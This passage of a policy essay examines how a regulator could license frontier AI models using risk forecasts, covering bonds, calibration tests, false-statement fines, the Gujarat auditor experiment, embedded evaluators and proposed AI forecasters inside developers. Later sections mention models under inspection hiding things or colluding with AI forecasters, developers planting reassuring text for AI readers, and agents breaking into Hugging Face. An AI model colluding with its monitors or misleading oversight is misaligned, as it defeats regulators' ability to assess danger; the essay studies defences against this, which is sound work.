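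Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2019) replaced the menu. Companies would keep 50 per cent of savings on costs that Ofgem could estimate independently with confidence, and 15 per cent on the rest. Ofgem reasoned that if it couldn't estimate a cost well, a company that underspent might simply have inflated its forecast. A separate incentive rewarded forecasts that beat an independent benchmark and fined companies 10 per cent of any costs that Ofgem removed as poorly justified. A revised version is still in use, and the consultancy Oxera (2025) reports that six of eight companies earned rewards in the latest round.

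Ofgem therefore offers its strongest financial incentives where it has its own figure to compare with the company's. An AI regulator would rarely have its own figure. It would also have fewer similar companies to compare, and the results would be much harder to measure than spending.

### Asking for a bond instead of a number

A bond is a sum that the developer deposits when it gets a licence and loses if the model crosses the threshold. A developer that values the licence at V, posts a bond of B and believes the chance of crossing is p expects to gain V − pB. It will apply only if p is below V/B, so a bond of ten times V keeps out developers that think the chance of crossing is above 10 per cent. The regulator doesn't have to ask for a forecast or find a way to score the applicants it turns away. American coal companies already post bonds before they get a mining permit, to cover the cost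 of restoring the land.

The regulator could combine this with a menu, letting a developer choose between strict security with no bond and lighter security with a $200 million bond. If lighter security saved $20 million, a developer that cared only about money would choose it only if it thought the chance of crossing the threshold was below 10 per cent.

To keep out developers that think the chance of danger is above 1 per cent, the regulator would have to set the bond at 100 times V. The developer would also have to deposit the money or insure it. A company with assets worth 2V that merely promised to pay 10V could lose no more than 2V, so it would apply whenever it thought the chance of danger was below 50 per cent. Someone else would have to test the model, because a developer could protect its deposit by testing badly. A partial refund for developers that report a crossing themselves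 would encourage reporting, but it would also make optimistic applications cheaper.

### How a calibrated forecaster can still mislead

Regulators could also encourage honesty by relying on a developer's forecasts only while its past forecasts remain calibrated. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) study a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, wants to influence a decision-maker and faces a heavy penalty for failing a calibration test. The decision-maker believes each forecast as long as the forecaster keeps passing the test.

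In Jain and Perchet's first example, the chance of rain is 80 per cent if it rained the day before and 20 per cent otherwise. A forecaster who announces these figures passes the test. So does one who mixes the two kinds of day and announces only 60 or 40 per cent, because it rains on 60 per cent of the days with the first forecast and 40 per cent of the days with the second. A forecaster who announces 100 and 0 per cent fails. The test therefore prevents exaggerated certainty but allows vagueness. Jain and Perchet prove that, over a long enough run, the forecaster can blend true probabilities in any proportions that keep the averages right. The forecaster can do as well this way as the persuader in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, who designs a test to win approval.

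A developer could use the same method on a regulator that refuses any model with more than a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. Suppose the developer submits 200 applications, knowing that half the models have a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous and the other half a 50 per cent chance.

| | Honest forecasts | Blended forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer reports | 5% for 100 models, 50% for 100 | 20% for 150 models, 50% for 50 |
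| Models licensed | 100 | 150 |
| Dangerous models licensed | 5 | 30 |
| Public's gain, at 10 per safe model and −40 per dangerous one | 750 | 0 |

The blended forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 150 models in the first group are dangerous. They also meet the weaker standard of decision calibration, yet the public gains nothing from the licences. Checking calibration protects the regulator from a forecaster that is often wrong, but not from one that chooses how much to reveal.

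The Brier score penalizes vagueness. The honest forecasts would score about 0.149 and the blended ones about 0.183, where lower is better. But a regulator that saw only the score of 0.183 wouldn't know that the developer could have done better, unless other developers were making sharper forecasts about similar models.

A good record doesn't prove knowledge either, because a forecaster who knows nothing about how events arise can still produce calibrated forecasts, according to a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that Jain and Perchet cite. Jain and Perchet's own results for an informed forecaster assume a long series of forecasts about a process that doesn't change, which frontier AI doesn't provide. With only a few models to judge by, a calibration test would be even less able to detect an uninformed forecaster.

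### Fines for false statements

Current laws punish false statements instead of scoring forecasts. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), California's law bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as well as those that large developers make about their safety frameworks. In both cases, the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The law caps fines at $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes, so the fine alone would hardly deter a lie that won a valuable licence. For the same company, the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $1.5 billion. The company would still expect to profit from a lie worth $1 billion if it thought the chance of being caught and paying in full was less than two-thirds.

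A ban on false statements can also discourage useful ones. Discussion of the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that companies can most easily avoid liability by not talking about catastrophic risk. Requiring a forecast in licence applications would remove that option, at least in dealings with the regulator.

### Proving that a forecast was dishonest

A developer's forecast of a 10 per cent chance of danger can be correct even if the model turns out to be dangerous, because that should happen with one in ten such forecasts. The developer lied only if it didn't believe the figure it gave.

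Outcomes alone are weak evidence of a lie. Suppose one developer in ten reports 10 per cent while believing 40 per cent, and the rest report 10 per cent correctly and honestly. If a model then crosses the threshold, the chance that its developer lied is only 31 per cent. If the same developer's next two models also crossed it, the chance would rise to 88 per cent, but the developer would already have built three dangerous models.

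A regulator can use records from the time of a forecast to establish whether it was honest, without waiting for the model. For example, the records might show that a developer told its board the chance was 40 per cent and told the regulator in the same week that it was 10 per cent. The regulator could therefore require developers to keep every internal forecast about a planned model, including superseded versions and the individual estimates of the staff who worked on them. A developer would need to explain an official forecast of 10 per cent if its staff's median estimate was 35 per cent. Its security budget and equipment orders might also show what it expected.

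These comparisons work only if each forecast has a date, a probability and a definite event. A developer could file a digital fingerprint of its forecasts with the regulator, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the documents. The forecasts themselves could stay confidential unless a dispute arose. In California, the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send the state are already exempt from public-records requests, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025).

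Developers may respond by writing less down. If a frank estimate could become evidence, managers might discuss it only in person, and the company would lose a useful planning tool. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a named executive to sign a numerical forecast and by interviewing the staff who prepared it. It should also make clear that it won't punish a developer just because its staff disagreed, since honest experts often disagree.

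If a developer leaves a document out of the archive, the regulator may find out only from an employee. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law protects whistleblowers who go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The whistleblowers need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. An employee who knew that a company had misreported its forecast of catastrophic risk could probably rely on the second ground. A misleading forecast about capability alone might not qualify, so a licensing law should protect reports about any forecast in an application.

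Protection from retaliation may not be enough to make people report problems. Several Boeing employees knew about the worrying simulator test, but none told the FAA. The US securities regulator offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. An AI regulator could do the same, but a share of a $1 million fine would mean little to an employee whose stock in the company is worth several times as much.

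## Can someone other than the developer make the forecast?

Someone else can make the forecast, but nobody independent of the developer yet knows its plans as well as it does. Outside evaluators can see a good deal of what happens inside a company, but the company largely sets the terms of their access. Forecasting panels are more independent but see much less. Before relying on any outside forecaster, a regulator should ask who chose it, who pays it and who decides what it sees.

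### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed how much these arrangements can affect what an auditor reports. Factories there that are likely to pollute heavily have to submit a yearly audit, and normally each factory hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different system for two years. They studied 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

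- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover a proper audit. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was usually less than the cost of taking the readings.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, chosen at random.
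- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new rules cut these false reports by 80 per cent. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, reduced their pollution the most.

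Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The regulator could already strike off auditors who filed false reports, but that threat hadn't been enough.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Forecasting AI capabilities is harder than auditing pollution, because an auditor only has to measure what is already coming out of a chimney.

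### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators?

AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, leaves this arrangement in place. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord calls on companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators or how much access they should get.

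Anthropic's first partner was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic's money, but if the two fell out, it could lose other business as well as the evaluation fee.

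OpenAI's choice of Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, raises a similar question. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

There is no evidence that any of these evaluators has softened a report, but a regulator could remove the temptation by copying the Gujarat design. It would keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign them at random, and pay them from a levy on developers. To check a test of an existing model, it could have a second team repeat it. To check a forecast, it could give a second team the same files and have that team make its own forecast before seeing the first.

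The regulator would have to check a larger share of the work than in Gujarat. If each report has a 20 per cent chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies 15 reports has a 96 per cent chance of facing at least one check, while an AI evaluator that falsifies two has a 36 per cent chance. With so few models to assess, the regulator could check every report. Finding a second team to do the checks may be harder, because few organizations can do this work and some specialize in one kind of danger.

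### What the embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has largely kept its pledge, though only for one team. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it began giving employee-like access in October to staff from METR, the non-profit that measures models' time horizons. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce on 16 November, but their access is narrower. The terms for two of the teams show the difference:

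| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and records |
| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, outside a few excluded subjects | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; assessors can ask for others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
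| Publishing | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

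Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

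Staff may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

None of the assignments OpenAI has announced involves forecasting what its next model will be able to do. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine the people controlling them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. An evaluator with this access would be well placed to start forecasting, but would also need to see plans for future models.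 Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture would then matter more, because a new architecture can make trends from earlier models useless for forecasting.

### What METR had to take on trust

An evaluator can have deep access and still rely on what the developer tells it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. For this review, Anthropic privately gave METR five passages that it had removed from the public report, a draft of its own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

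METR could check whether Anthropic's reasoning was coherent and compare some of it with its own measurements. But where a fact appeared only in Anthropic's answers, METR had to trust that the answers were true and complete. METR tries to mark the conclusions that draw on private evidence. A regulator could go further and require evaluators to state whether they measured each important fact, found it in the developer's records or only heard it from the developer.

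METR had more direct evidence in another exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the redactions omit nothing important to METR's conclusions. That assurance covers only information that METR saw and couldn't publish, so it doesn't rule out that a company withheld documents from METR or didn't mention a stronger model.

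Time also limits what evaluators can check. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

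### Governments, panels and markets

Government testers don't rely on fees from developers. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release and sometimes work together. But this testing is voluntary in the United States, so a developer can still influence what the government sees.

If passed, the FRONTIER Act would license private assessors, called independent verification organizations, and give them a legal role. But the developers would hire them. The threat of losing their licence might keep the assessors honest, though a similar threat failed in Gujarat.

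The main alternatives to the developer's own forecast compare roughly like this:

| Forecaster | Access to the developer's plans | Skill | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Whatever the law or the developer allows | Good if it can hire experts | High | Slow to build, faster once staffed |
| Embedded evaluator | Deep, but the developer sets limits | Strong at testing, little record of forecasting | Weaker if the developer chooses or pays it | Weeks to months |
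| Forecasting panel | Usually public information only | Mixed on AI | High | Weeks |
| Public prediction market | Public information, plus any that insiders trade on | Depends on who trades | High, unless traders have a stake | Minutes, if enough people trade |
| AI systems inside the developer | Nearly everything, if the law requires it | Unproven on this task | Depends on who builds them | Hours |

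Forecasting panels have badly misjudged some AI benchmarks, but a regulator can still use them to see what well-informed people without the developer's private knowledge expect. A developer whose forecast is far lower than the panel's should have to explain what it knows that the panel doesn't.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 5 cents, the price implies that the event has roughly a 5 per cent chance of happening. Abaluck (2026) notes in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that each contract needs plenty of trading for its price to be accurate. Suppose a trader could show with a month of research that the chance is really 10 per cent. If she can buy only $1,000 worth of contracts before the price rises, her expected gain is $1,000, which is poor pay for a month's work.

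Abaluck suggests that developers could also run internal markets, giving employees money that they must use to trade. This would draw on the knowledge of people who work on the model. But employees might hesitate to bet on danger if their managers could see the trades, and their shares in the company could be worth far more than any winnings. An engineer who bet that a model would fail a test could make it fail by testing it badly. A regulator using such a market should run it itself, keep the trades anonymous and have someone other than the traders do the tests.

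### AI forecasters inside every laboratory

Abaluck, an economist, proposes that AI systems make the forecasts from inside each developer. His scheme would work like this:

1. A government agency or its contractor builds several AI forecasters, using frontier models from different companies.
2. The forecasters get read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes.
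3. Each one independently estimates the probability of specified events over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that the developer's current or planned work goes ahead.
4. A rule fixed in advance combines the estimates for different dangers into one headline figure.
5. If that figure passes a threshold, the developer pauses frontier development and people carry out an extensive audit.
6. Work resumes once the forecast danger from resuming has stayed low enough for a fixed period.

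The last step has to use the forecasters' estimate of the danger from resuming the project. A paused project does little harm, so if they estimated the danger during the pause, the figure would fall as soon as work stopped and the developer could start again without fixing anything.

Abaluck wants each question to be as precise as a betting contract. In his example, forecasters assume that OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 by a set date without enhanced biological safeguards, and they estimate the chance that it contributes substantially to an incident killing at least a million people within the following year. That is a forecast of harm, but for a training licence a regulator might do better to ask whether the model will cross a capability threshold, since tests could settle that within months.

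The rule for combining dangers could also change the overall risk figure a great deal. Abaluck suggests that the rule might use the largest single risk. With five independent dangers at 3 per cent each, the overall figure would then be 3 per cent, although the chance of at least one disaster would be 14 per cent. He leaves the threshold for a pause to later work, but says that a 10 per cent risk of extinction within a year would require immediate action.

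### How good are AI forecasters?

Abaluck's evidence comes from ForecastBench, a public test in which people and AI models predict a wide range of events. He finds that the best models have continued to improve since 2024 and now appear to match the median member of the public, but still do worse than superforecasters. Picking whichever model did best in each round would overstate the models' skill by rewarding luck, so he also reports results for the model expected to do best based on earlier rounds.

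The comparison with people is indirect because the people answered only one set of questions, in July 2024. Abaluck links the two periods through two older models that took part in six rounds during 2025. The questions also weren't about a developer's unreleased models. The models in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* did poorly on a task closer to licensing, predicting how training runs would go.

An AI forecaster with access to a developer's private files might do much better, but nobody has shown this yet. Abaluck proposes testing it on events that happen often, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. It could also be tested on predicting how much a new model speeds up AI research. For example, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview made a small AI model train about 52 times faster, while a skilled person made it train 4 times faster. If the AI forecaster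 predicted several such results better than superforecasters and markets did, a regulator would have reason to take its forecasts seriously.

Predicting common events well wouldn't prove that the forecasters could predict rare ones, just as superforecasters' skill on world events didn't carry over to AI benchmarks. Checking forecasts of rare disasters directly would take too long, because a forecast can be several times too low and still look accurate for years.

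### Hiding, colluding and keeping secrets

A developer could hide information from the forecasters to avoid a pause. Abaluck would punish deliberate concealment with heavy fines, loss of permission to train models and, in some cases, criminal charges, and would have auditors check whether the files were complete. Auditors could detect a missing training log more easily than an unrecorded conversation. A developer could also fill its research notes with reassuring text meant for an AI reader, so the forecasters should give more weight to raw test results than to anyone's description of them.

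The models under inspection might hide things too, or collude with the forecasters. To guard against this, Abaluck proposes using models from several companies, keeping developers from knowing which ones, and raising an alarm if a forecaster communicates with the system it is assessing. But only a few companies make frontier models, and all of them would be subject to the scheme. Models from different companies may also share blind spots because they learn from similar data. Abaluck accepts that the scheme can't prevent all evasion and doesn't treat it as a substitute for other safety measures.

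Secrecy is another difficulty. If an Anthropic model read all of OpenAI's code, OpenAI would worry about Anthropic learning its secrets. Abaluck would run the forecasters on secure computers with no outgoing connection and release only the probabilities and, for the regulator, sealed explanations. A developer ordered to stop a costly training run would then see the probability but not the reasoning behind it, and would probably go to court. If the agency copied every developer's files to one place, it would also create an extraordinary target for thieves.

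For now, a regulator could reasonably order an inspection when an AI forecaster gives a high forecast. It shouldn't cancel an inspection or let a paused project restart based on a low one, because nobody has validated these forecasters on the events that matter most.

### Do several forecasts help?

Averaging forecasts reduces errors that differ from one forecaster to another, but not errors they share. If n forecasters each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is:

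σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose five forecasters are each typically wrong by 10 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because they all use the developer's test results. The average of their forecasts is still typically wrong by 9.2 points, and adding more such forecasters cannot bring that below 8.9. The average of two forecasts with uncorrelated errors would typically be wrong by 7.1 points.

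If the developer's testers drew out only half of a model's ability, five forecasts based on their results could agree closely and all be far too low. A regulator might mistake that agreement for confirmation. It would learn more from forecasters who used different evidence. An embedded evaluator could use the developer's files, a panel could use public trends, and a government institute could run its own tests on the developer's existing models. If their forecasts disagreed, the regulator could look for the reason.

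### What the regulator has to know for itself

Suppose an embedded evaluator puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 2 per cent and a government institute puts it at 20 per cent. Averaging them to get 11 per cent may give the wrong answer whichever forecaster is right, so the regulator needs staff who can work out whether the evaluator tested the model too weakly or the institute misread a trend. These staff need to include people who have elicited capabilities from frontier models and fitted scaling laws, specialists in biology and cybersecurity, and someone to score past forecasts for accuracy.

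Few governments can easily hire people able to make these forecasts. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports that AI companies can pay orders of magnitude more than governments, and that even Britain's institute, with roughly ten times the funding of CAISI, has far less than it should. It suggests higher pay, faster hiring and a reserve of private-sector experts that the government could call on in an emergency. Reservists might own shares in the companies they would judge, so the regulator would also need rules on conflicts of interest.

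Winter and Bullock oppose drug-style licensing for now, partly because governments have been bad at predicting technology. They want governments to build expertise first, so that they can regulate competently if necessary. They accept that regulators with more power may be tempted to use it too early, and would rely on elected officials to restrain those regulators. But they argue that even private regulation needs a capable public office to decide which private bodies can regulate.

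Expertise takes years to build, so a government that may want licensing later has reason to start building it now, and could begin by collecting information. Winter and Bullock describe an abandoned American proposal that would have made developers report their internal safety test results, among other things. They estimate that about five companies would have had to send one email every few months. The reports would have given officials practice at reading developers' evidence before any licence depended on it.
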